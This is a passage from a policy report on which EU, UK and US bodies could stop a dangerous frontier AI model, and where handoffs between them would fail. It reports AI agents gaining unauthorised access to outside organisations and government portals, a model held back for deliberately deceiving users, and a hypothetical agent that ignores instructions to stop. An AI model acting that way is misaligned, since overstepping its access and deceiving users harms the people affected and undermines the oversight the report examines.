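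A developer could also challenge the legal basis for this power. The Commission wrote the procedural rules itself, under articles that let it set the details of evaluations and fines. Those articles don't mention interim measures, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act provides for them in its main text. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it request a restriction, and that an interim measure is only an urgent version of that request. The Commission would still be wise to cite Article 93 in the order, because Article 101 expressly allows fines for ignoring an Article 93 measure but doesn't mention interim measures.

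Developers normally have a right to comment before the Commission acts against them. The recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives them the procedural rights from the EU's general law on product checks, Regulation 2019/1020. Under that law, a company has at least ten working days to respond to a planned measure. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can act first, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review its decision. The company can also sue, but the EU's decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

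The head of the AI Office can't issue a recall in the office's own name, because "AI Office" in the Act legally means the Commission, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* points out. The 27 commissioners take decisions collectively, but they have a written procedure for urgent ones and can empower one commissioner to act for them. The obvious candidate is Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president responsible for technology. Officials would still have to draft the order, consult the Commission's lawyers and probably brief the president's office.

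The Commission has never taken a model off the market, so any timetable is partly guesswork. The reporting deadlines below come from the Code of Practice, and the minimum hearing period comes from Regulation 2019/1020. The other figures are estimates.

| Step | Urgent case | Ordinary case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's first report | Up to 5 days for a cyberattack, 10 for a death | The same |
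| Questions to the developer | Hours or days | 3 to 8 weeks |
| Evaluation of the model | None | 1 to 4 months |
| Developer's chance to comment | After the order | At least 10 working days |
| Drafting and approval | 1 to 3 days | 2 to 6 weeks |
| Total | About 1 to 2 weeks | About 3 to 9 months |

Most of the delay in the urgent case comes before the Commission learns of the incident. If a hospital or a journalist reported it on the first day, an order might follow within the week. That would still be much slower than the US order in June, which took Anthropic's models offline the same evening.

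### What national authorities can do

National market surveillance authorities check that products on sale are safe and legal. They supervise most AI systems in their own countries, but not the models inside them.

If such an authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act, it can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't, the authority can ban the system nationally. It must tell the Commission and the other member states, which can object, and the Commission then decides whether the ban was justified.

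The July amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, moved enforcement for some of the most widely used AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone enforces the Act for a system whose provider also developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions for regulated products such as medical devices and for systems used in critical infrastructure, law enforcement, finance and the courts.

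| AI system | Who enforces the AI Act |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on its own model | AI Office |
| A German company's recruitment tool, built on an OpenAI model | German authority for the tool, AI Office for the model |
| A developer's own safety system for a power grid | National authority for the system, AI Office for the model |

France therefore can't ban ChatGPT on its own under the AI Act. Its authority can ask the AI Office to investigate, but the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. If a national authority needs information about a model to finish investigating a high-risk system, it may wait up to 30 days for that information. Officials would surely move faster if people were dying, but the amendments don't set a shorter deadline for emergencies.

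In return, the AI Office got stronger powers over the systems it supervises. The text (Council of the European Union, 2026) lets AI Office officials enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and, if the company has broken the rules, reclaim the cost of their work. It also gives the AI Office all the powers that national authorities have under Article 14(4) of Regulation 2019/1020. One of these could be very important against a company with no offices in Europe, because it lets the AI Office require internet companies to restrict access to the company's website or app if the company won't cooperate and nothing else will remove a serious risk.

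National authorities also have few rules to enforce, because most duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Some authorities were barely set up. According to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), only eight member states had told the Commission about their contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

For now, a data protection authority may be able to act faster than any other body in Europe. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a bug exposed some ChatGPT users' data, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day and restored it four weeks later, after making changes. The authority acted under the GDPR, which the Omnibus's new division of responsibility for AI systems does not affect. But it could act only because there was a problem with personal data, and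 there might not be one if an AI agent shut down a power station.

### The AI Office's staff and record

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) says that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. The unit can call on outside experts and the scientific panel. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has become the office's lead scientific adviser. The Omnibus says that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but makes this subject to the normal budget process, so it doesn't guarantee any particular sum.

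The office prefers to talk to developers first. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical talks "a first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers when those aren't sufficient. Talks probably get more out of a cooperative developer than a legal demand would, but they depend on the developer mentioning the problem. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

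The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began and 44 days after the break-in. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency. Developers of the most capable models had to answer extra questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

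The AI Office called each letter a "simple request for information", which could wrongly suggest that answering is optional. A company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request about an AI system under the Omnibus. Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction, and Article 101 allows fines for ignoring any Article 91 request.

On 11 September, a Commission spokesman reminded developers that the Commission could restrict or recall models "in extreme cases". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised this power publicly in connection with specific incidents. A month later, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the questions concerned the Hugging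 Face break-in and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, because it has an exemption for testing. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone or restricted a model since August, so the urgent route seems to be untested. Four months is a short time, though, and the requests may still lead to further action.

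### Who would coordinate the member states?

If attackers used a frontier model to shut down hospitals in six EU countries on the same morning, the AI Office could deal with the model's developer, but each country would manage its own emergency response. The EU would help them coordinate through arrangements it designed mainly for other kinds of crisis.

The Council of the EU adopted a blueprint for cyber crises in June 2025. It describes how several existing groups should cooperate:

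- The CSIRTs network connects the national cyber response teams. Its members could compare technical evidence and might be the first to notice that the six attacks looked alike.
- EU-CyCLONe connects the officials who manage cyber crises in each country. They would put together a shared picture of the damage and advise their governments.
- The Council's Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) arrangements bring together ambassadors or ministers, the Commission and outside experts when a crisis needs political decisions.

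The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency (Ireland until the end of 2026, then Lithuania) decides whether to activate the IPCR, usually after consulting the countries affected. None of these groups can give orders to a developer or to a member state that would rather handle the problem alone.

The hospital attacks would easily fit the blueprint. EU law calls a cyber incident "large-scale" if it significantly affects at least two member states or exceeds one member state's capacity to respond, whatever the cause. The IPCR covers a wider range of crises. Governments have used it for migration, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, and could use it for a poisoning campaign that an AI model had made possible. Health authorities would separately warn each other through the EU's early warning system for cross-border health threats.

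None of these arrangements appears to contain a procedure for a crisis caused by an AI model, or to give the AI Office a fixed role in one. In the hospital attacks, this gap might matter little for the first few hours, when the priority is to get the computers working. It would matter more once someone suspected a particular model, because the response teams would need the developer's records and the AI Office has the legal power to demand them. The arrangements are least suited to a finding that a model has a dangerous capability, because nothing has broken yet and the people who run a cyber crisis network may have no reason to meet.

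### Would an order work?

On paper, the EU has the clearest power of the three jurisdictions. The AI Act lists restriction, withdrawal and recall, specifies who can request them and sets a penalty for refusing. US officials had to stretch export law to get Fable and Mythos taken down, and the UK's AISI has no statutory powers. An EU order would also be easier to follow than the American one, because blocking users by country, as OpenAI did in Italy, is much easier than blocking them by nationality.

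The Commission has some leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic even though their models run on American servers, because both companies want European customers and could lose far more than the fine by defying it. If they defied it, the AI Office might still be able to block their services in Europe. But such an order protects Europeans mainly from models used in Europe. A criminal elsewhere could keep using the same model to attack a hospital in Hamburg, and the Commission would have to ask the developer or the US government to stop it. A recall also couldn't reach every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

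The gap is bigger for unreleased models, because there is no product to withdraw. If the exemption for testing applies, the Commission might have no power to stop a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, even if the victim were a European company.

If the urgent route survives a legal challenge, the small staff is a bigger obstacle to quick action than slow procedure. Before the Commission could issue an interim order, staff would have to understand the model well enough to explain why its developer had probably broken the law, perhaps over a weekend and against objections from the company's lawyers. An evaluation unit of 36 people might manage that for one emergency. If two developers had emergencies in the same week, or if one flaw affected several companies' models, the AI Office would probably have to rely on the developers to stop their own models.

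## Who would act in the UK?

If a frontier model caused an emergency in the UK, officials could be working on it within hours, but none of them could simply order the developer to switch the model off. AISI, the government body that knows most about frontier models, has no statutory powers. Regulators could stop particular uses of the model, and ministers could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The government would almost certainly ask the developer for help before trying either.

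### How AISI gets access to models

The government created AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It has more than 100 technical specialists and, judging by Transformer's comparison of AISI with its US counterpart, a budget of just under $90 million a year. In the parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan described AISI's role as building evidence about AI's risks to inform government decisions.

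Developers let AISI test models before release. Some, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed memorandums of understanding with the UK government, but these aren't legally binding. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI can't compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. AISI also can't make a developer report an incident, hand over its logs or stop running a model.

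AISI needs the US government's goodwill too. The Commerce Department's June order cut it off from Fable and Mythos while it was evaluating them. In October, Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent weeks working with developers and US officials to preserve AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) describes the talks, which ran from a gathering hosted by the King in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. They succeeded, and AISI was soon testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But if AISI lost access again during an emergency, the government might not have weeks to negotiate.

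### What AISI can do without powers

AISI has influence largely because it finds flaws that developers want to fix. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of its findings alongside their models.

AISI also reports on the industry as a whole. In December 2025, it found that its testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they tried. However, CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* reports that the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way past a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Developers had their own reasons to improve their safeguards, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to AISI.

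AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became AISI's interim director in September 2025. The partnership should help in an emergency because the NCSC knows the hospitals and power companies that might be affected, and AISI knows the models and their developers. If an agent started deleting a hospital's files, AISI could try to reproduce the behaviour and tell the NCSC whether other organisations using the same model were at risk.

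The NCSC can't give orders to private companies either. In August 2026 it advised organisations to limit AI agents' access, monitor the agents and keep the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). A hospital that followed this advice could stop its agent without waiting for the developer or the government.

### The promised AI bill

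Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In government, it agreed with a Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation and said it would soon consult on proposals. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* adds that the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. Even if it had done so, AISI might still have lacked the power to give developers orders.

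The government doesn't appear to have published the consultation or a bill by early December 2026. In July 2025, a member of Parliament asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. The minister replied in *AI Security Institute* (Clark, 2025) that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the "point of use". Under this approach, the medical regulator deals with AI in medical devices and the financial regulator with AI in banks.

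In September 2026 the government declined to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from outside the government very rarely become law. But ministers were exploring narrower powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

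### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK's nearest thing to a frontier AI law is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill itself would strengthen the security rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. According to *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, a summary by the trade body ADS, it would let a secretary of state instruct regulators and the organisations they oversee, for example to isolate high-risk systems. A minister could presumably make a power company disconnect a dangerous AI agent, but the agent's developer could keep running it for other customers.

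The government proposed its AI amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the aim is to find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and that detailed regulations and a consultation will follow.

Smith (2026) reads the amendment much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could count as a "critical supplier" wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its products, require it to run its own tests and penalise it for refusing. If Smith is right, the bill would give the UK legal power over frontier developers for the first time. But the power to inspect and test wouldn't let the government stop a model, and the bill might not cover a developer with no customers in essential services.

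None of this would help with an incident today. A major vote on the bill was due on 24 November, according to *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026), and the bill doesn't appear to have become law by early December. ComplianceHub.Wiki, which tracks the bill, expects most of its effects around 2028, because ministers must first consult on and write the detailed regulations.

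### The first hours of an emergency

Suppose criminals use a hosted frontier model to shut down the computers of ten hospitals in England on a Saturday morning. The hospitals would call the health service's cyber team and the NCSC. Existing regulations give them up to 72 hours to make a formal report, but they would want help long before then. The National Crime Agency would investigate the criminals.

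The UK gives each crisis a lead department, usually the one responsible for the affected service in normal times. In this case, that would be the Department of Health and Social Care. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services, so their governments would join the response if the attack spread there.

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates other departments, would support the lead department. If the crisis was serious enough, it would convene COBR, the committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms where it meets. The prime minister or another senior minister chairs COBR, and officials from the NCSC, the police and the affected departments attend. It can meet within hours, but it has no legal powers of its own, so ministers carry out its decisions using whatever powers their departments have. The most urgent job would be to get the developer to cut off the criminals,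 and the best ministers could do might be to have someone at AISI phone a contact at the company.

The nearest precedent is WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted at least a third of England's NHS trusts in May 2017. The National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, found that the health department had a plan but hadn't tested it locally, so it wasn't immediately clear who should lead the response. A security researcher stopped the attack on the first evening by registering a web address that acted as an off switch. COBR met under the home secretary the next day.

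Choosing a lead department would be harder if an agent escaped its developer's control and spread through many companies' networks. Narayan, the AI minister, works in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, the NCSC and AISI are helping to plan for incidents involving agents. An AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance reports to the prime minister. The Cabinet Office could quickly choose a department to lead, but that department might never have rehearsed for this kind of crisis.

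Narayan described the planning in October as "first steps". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. The government is also using AI to strengthen its own defences. Two pilot projects found and fixed 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments and other public bodies.

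The National Risk Register, the public version of the government's list of emergencies to prepare for, gives little guidance on who should lead in an AI emergency. The government assigns each emergency on the list to a department, which is supposed to prepare for it. The 2023 register treated AI as a "chronic" risk, one that develops over years, and in 2025 the government moved chronic risks to a separate document. The 2025 register covers cyberattacks on health services, energy networks and other infrastructure, whether or not the attackers use AI, but has no entry for an emergency caused by an AI system acting on its own.

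### Emergency regulations

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act lets the government make temporary laws before Parliament has voted on them. The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can do so alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. The Act sets three conditions:

- An emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen.
- The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or reduce its effects, because existing laws might be too slow or not effective enough.
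- The need is urgent.

The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or a war or act of terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare can include deaths, injuries, damage to property, and disruption to health services, transport, communications or supplies of money, food, water or energy. The attack on ten hospitals would easily qualify. The Act would apply even though the model was running on servers in the US, because it covers events outside the UK that threaten damage inside it.

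The necessity condition would be harder to meet. If the developer had already suspended the criminals' accounts, ministers would struggle to explain why they needed to regulate it. The Act is therefore most useful against a developer that refuses to help or disputes the danger.

The discovery that a model has a dangerous capability is less likely to count as an emergency. If tests showed that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, but its developer had no plans to release it, ministers could hardly argue that an emergency was about to happen. They would have a better case if the developer was going to publish the model's weights the next day. The theft of weights probably wouldn't qualify by itself, since the list doesn't include a company's loss of its secrets. Ministers would need to show that the thief was likely to cause other serious damage soon.

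If the conditions are met, the regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. Ministers could ban people from using a model, order a data centre to shut it down, or seize the computers running it. They could also make disobeying a crime punishable by up to three months in prison. The regulations must be proportionate and can't amend the Human Rights Act, and judges can strike them down.

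Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even if approved, they lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones.

It is unclear whether the regulations could bind a developer in California. Parliament can make laws about what people do abroad, so in principle ministers could too. But beyond the UK itself, the Act specifically mentions only the surrounding seas, and British judges usually presume that a law applies only within the UK unless its wording clearly shows otherwise. Even if the regulations did apply, the UK would have no way to enforce them inside an American data centre.

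Ministers would do better to give orders within the UK, where they could require internet providers to block the service and companies to disconnect their agents. They would have more leverage over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, than over a developer with only a sales office there. But a UK block would have the same weakness as an EU order, because a criminal abroad could still use the model against a British hospital.

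No government appears to have used Part 2 since the Act became law in 2004. During COVID-19, ministers relied on public health law and a new Act that Parliament passed in less than a week. Parliament moved even faster on Saturday 12 April 2025, when it met specially and passed a law allowing the business secretary to give orders to steel companies, to stop British Steel closing its blast furnaces. If an AI emergency developed over days, ministers might prefer this route, because an Act of Parliament would be much harder to challenge in court than regulations made under Part 2. But officials could enter the steelworks in Lincolnshire and take charge, which they might not be able to do with an AI system run from abroad.

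### What regulators could do first

Regulators could act without declaring an emergency, but each covers only part of the problem.

| Regulator | What it could do | Minimum notice in an urgent case | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Order a company to stop using personal data in a certain way | 24 hours | There must be a breach of data protection law |
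| Ofcom, which regulates online safety | Demand information, or ask a court to have a service blocked | None fixed; a court must approve a block | It covers only certain online services |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Suspend the supply of a medical device for up to six months | None fixed | The product must be a medical device |
| Financial Conduct Authority | Restrict what a financial firm does | None; restrictions can start at once | It covers the bank using a model, not normally the developer |

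The ICO is probably the quickest way to reach a foreign developer directly, since UK data protection law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the UK. It has a power similar to the one Italy's data protection authority used against ChatGPT in 2023, but has been more cautious. In October 2023 it warned Snap that it might have to stop offering its My AI chatbot in the UK, and seven months later it closed the case without a ban.

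Ofcom can move fast when a harm is public. In the Grok case, it contacted X on 5 January 2026, gave the company until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. But the Online Safety Act was written mainly for social media and search engines, and doesn't clearly cover a chatbot that talks to only one person at a time. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons in May that the government had since taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots under the rules. Those powers would do little about an agent that attacks a company's servers, because the rules deal with harmful content.

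If the Treasury designates a supplier as a "critical third party", financial regulators can demand information from it and give it orders about the services it provides to financial firms. They can't do this to a developer that hasn't been designated, even if half the country's banks use its model.

### Should AISI have statutory powers?

Ministers have defended the present arrangement by arguing that regulators understand how people use AI in their own fields. The arrangement works well for a faulty medical device but badly for an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no regulated product. Ministers seem to have partly accepted this, since they are now considering how the cyber bill could deal with loss of control and near-miss reporting.

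The House of Commons committee that covers business and science wants much more. In *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), published on 18 November, it identified ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of any power to get access to models, require incident reports, or restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee praised AISI's work but said that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

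ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI and drew up Sobel's bill, wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. Members of the House of Lords have called for emergency powers such as a "kill switch" for dangerous systems, according to *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026). *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, takes a more gradual view. It suggests that the country may eventually need a frontier AI regulator, and that ministers could perhaps hold interim powers.

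Binding rules might lead developers to release their models later in the UK, or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The difference between the UK and the EU is consistent with stricter rules causing delays, but it is small, and the UK had delays without any frontier AI law. A delay could still do harm if British defenders had to wait for a model that attackers elsewhere were already using.

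As with CAISI, developers might share less with AISI if it could give them orders. The government could avoid this by giving the powers to a minister or Ofcom instead.

Some of the powers the committee wants would also be more useful than others, because the UK hosts few of the models it depends on. A British order to stop a model would mostly affect British users. It could protect patients from a malfunctioning agent, but not from a foreign attacker. Requiring developers to report incidents and hand over logs would help in both cases, and those that want British customers would have good reason to comply. This requirement would also be less likely to delay a release, because developers would have to do very little until something went wrong.

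## Where would the handoffs fail?

A handoff, where one body passes information or responsibility to another, is weakest between the people who discover a problem and the officials who have power over the model. If an AI agent disrupted hospitals in several countries, cyber agencies would probably know within hours, but the EU's AI Office, which can order a model off the market, might wait days for a report. If a developer found before release that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer might not have to tell any government.

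The two incidents that follow are invented, and the deadlines in them are those of early December 2026.

### Illustration 1: an agent locks hospitals out of their records

Suppose a software company sells hospitals an agent that manages staff accounts. The agent runs on a frontier model that a large Californian developer hosts in the US. At 9 a.m. in Hamburg on Monday 7 December 2026, just after an update to the model, the agent starts locking doctors out of patient records in Hamburg, Leeds and Ohio. It ignores instructions to stop. It is midnight at the developer's office. A patient in Hamburg dies that afternoon, and by evening Hamburg time the developer knows its model was involved.

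| Time | Who knows | Who must be told | Who can act | Who is likely to wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First hour | Hospital staff, who may suspect criminals | Nobody yet | The hospitals, by disconnecting the agent | The developer, which has had no alert |
| First day | Cyber agencies and, by evening, the developer | Germany's cybersecurity agency, by the Hamburg hospital; the police or a similar authority, by the developer, if patients are still in imminent danger | The developer, by undoing the update; cyber agencies, by helping the hospitals | CAISI, AISI and the AI Office, if nobody has called them |
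| First week | Testers and regulators, at least from the news | British authorities, by the Leeds hospital within 72 hours; the AI Office within 5 days, if this counts as a serious cybersecurity breach | The AI Office, by demanding records or ordering a restriction | US agencies, while they settle who is leading |
| Day 15 | Most of these bodies, each with part of the evidence | The AI Office, by day 10, about the death; Cal OES, by day 15 | The same bodies, and the FTC if it opens an investigation | Nearly everyone, if the developer says it has fixed the fault |

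By Monday night, the German cybersecurity agency may know that a hospital's systems failed and a patient died, but not that a frontier model was responsible. The developer knows about the model, but if the five-day deadline doesn't cover an agent that malfunctioned, it could report the death to the AI Office as late as 17 December and still meet the Code of Practice, though perhaps not the AI Act's ban on undue delay. A phone call from the German agency could save most of that time, but the EU's crisis arrangements don't appear to make anyone responsible for calling.

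In Europe, a German authority supervises the software company's agent, and the AI Office supervises the model inside it. Until someone works out whether the fault lies in the update or in how the company set up its agent, both supervisors could wait, each reasonably expecting the other to act first.

The Ohio hospital doesn't have to tell CISA about the problem, because CIRCIA's reporting duties aren't in force. CISA might first hear about it from London or Berlin. In Britain, the health department would lead the response and AISI could try to reproduce the fault, but neither could order the developer to undo the update.

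The developer would probably undo it anyway once a large customer complained. The danger might then be greatest at a hospital in a fourth country that uses the same agent and has had no warning. Restarting the agent is another weak point because no US or British agency is responsible for checking the fix first.

### Illustration 2: a model that helps with biological weapons

Now suppose the same developer is testing an unreleased model that it plans to launch in late January. On Monday 7 December, its testers find that the model gives a novice serious help with making a biological weapon.

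| Time | Who knows | Who must be told | Who can act | Who is likely to wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First hour | A few testers | Nobody | The developer, by restricting access to the model | The testers, who want to repeat the experiment |
| First day | The developer's leaders | Nobody | The developer, by postponing the launch | The leaders, who want to be sure before they call a government |
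| First week | CAISI and AISI, if the developer tells them or they have tested the model | Nobody | The White House, by asking for a delay; BIS, by trying to restrict exports | AISI and the AI Office, if US officials want to review the finding first |
| Day 15 | Perhaps a few officials with security clearances | Nobody | The same bodies; Brussels has no product to withdraw | Health agencies, which may have heard nothing |

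The developer's first compulsory report could be its quarterly summary to Cal OES, if it has assessed the risk of using the model internally. The AI Office would get a full report around the launch, or up to three weeks later. If the developer cancelled the launch, the AI Office might never get one.

Developers sometimes cancel releases. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model tended to deceive users deliberately. OpenAI announced the decision itself. A company that found its model could help make biological weapons would have more reason to keep quiet, since an announcement would tell terrorists what such models can do.

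Stopping one model also wouldn't end the danger if a competitor was a few months behind. The government would want to use those months to strengthen defences outside the AI industry, for instance by asking companies that make DNA to order to check their customers more carefully. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran an exercise about a biological threat and then proposed, in *Infinite Potential*, better biological surveillance and early warning, and monitoring of how the technology spreads. Most of the people who would do this work are outside the AI agencies, so someone with access to the finding would have to decide to tell them.

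### From the developer to the right agency

OpenAI's models broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June 2026, during internal training and testing. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The models accessed non-public files, but not individuals' medical records.

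OpenAI found the suspected breaches in mid-August, while reviewing its tests after the Hugging Face break-in. On 10 September it told the Australian agency that runs Medicare. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who made the breaches public on 23 September, complained that the only notice had been an email to a generic government inbox. OpenAI said it had wanted to investigate and give a full account first. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and offered to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents.

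The delay was partly a matter of judgement. A developer with incomplete evidence has to choose between reporting quickly, at the risk of being wrong, and taking longer to check its findings. OpenAI now says it should have shared its preliminary findings. It also initially chose not to disclose a fourth incident, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, because the models' activity looked consistent with public access.

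In the US, the EU and the UK, a developer could struggle to reach the people who need a warning outside the government's AI body. For example, it may know its contacts at CAISI or AISI well but not know whom to call at a state health department. The EU's AI Office has a reporting template, but the template is of little use to a hospital that needs to be warned immediately.

### From the testers to someone with power

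If CAISI or AISI concluded that a developer had misjudged a dangerous model, it would have to persuade another body to act. In June, the Commerce Department acted, and officials still disagree with reporters about how much CAISI's testing influenced its order.

The British route is even less certain, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) may have nobody to hand the problem to. A regulator can act only within its field, and ministers would struggle to use emergency powers against a model that its developer isn't about to release. AISI isn't asking for powers of its own. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI wants to help the industry develop good practice and isn't "seeking to mandate requirements".

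The AI Office in Brussels has both the testers and the enforcement powers, so it needs no handoff between testing and enforcement. Its difficulty is getting the evidence early enough to use those powers.

### From cyber responders to the people who supervise models

A hospital's security team can see which files an intruder opened, but may be unable to tell that the intruder was a model. Hugging Face suspected a frontier developer within days but couldn't tell which one. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that officials could miss early warnings for this reason. It also notes that Microsoft published a mistaken explanation of how Chinese hackers had broken into its cloud systems in 2023. Since Microsoft got the cause wrong months after an attack on its own systems,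 a hospital could easily get it wrong on the first day.

Cyber responders could partly solve this by asking every victim whether an AI agent had access to the affected systems. They would then need a contact at the AI Office, CAISI or AISI. The UK may be closest to having one because the NCSC and AISI already work together. But in October the Cabinet Office said the two were still working out how to respond to incidents involving agents.

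### From a secret finding to a public warning

The cryptographic findings of December 2026 reached the NSA and Britain's NCSC confidentially, and many people then confused the NSA's vague public warning with separate research by Anthropic. It was probably right to keep the methods secret, but a short public statement that the warning did not concern Anthropic's research would have had little downside.

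Classification can also keep a finding from other officials. Egan and colleagues cite the 9/11 Commission, which concluded that the US government had the intelligence it needed to anticipate the attacks, but that it was scattered among agencies. They worry that "need-to-know" rules make officials too reluctant to share.

In the second illustration, a health agency would need to know which kind of pathogen to look for, but not how to make it. Someone with a security clearance would have to write a version without the dangerous details. None of the public plans for AI incidents assigns that task.

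### From a state to the federal government

Cal OES doesn't have to pass a developer's report to the federal government, and neither will New York's DIGIT from January. Outsiders can't tell whether California has ever forwarded one.

The Cruise case shows that a handoff can depend on officials happening to talk to each other. California's DMV learned of the missing crash footage from another government agency, not from the company. If a report about a frontier model stayed with state officials in California, CISA might not be able to connect it with a call from a hospital in Ohio.

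### From Washington to Brussels and London

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes this justification: "Because they're American companies".

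Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic hadn't submitted a model to AISI. The White House then changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again share models with AISI before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days.

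Seventeen days is longer than the period in either illustration. If a developer had discovered its model's biological capability during that time, AISI might not have had a copy to test. The US had a reasonable argument for going first, since a model that can find flaws in American power stations is safer in fewer hands, although British power stations may have the same flaws.

The European Commission would probably learn less than the British government. The Americans briefed the NCSC on the December findings, but no public account mentions them briefing the Commission. They may have done so in secret.

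### What the cross-border agreements cover

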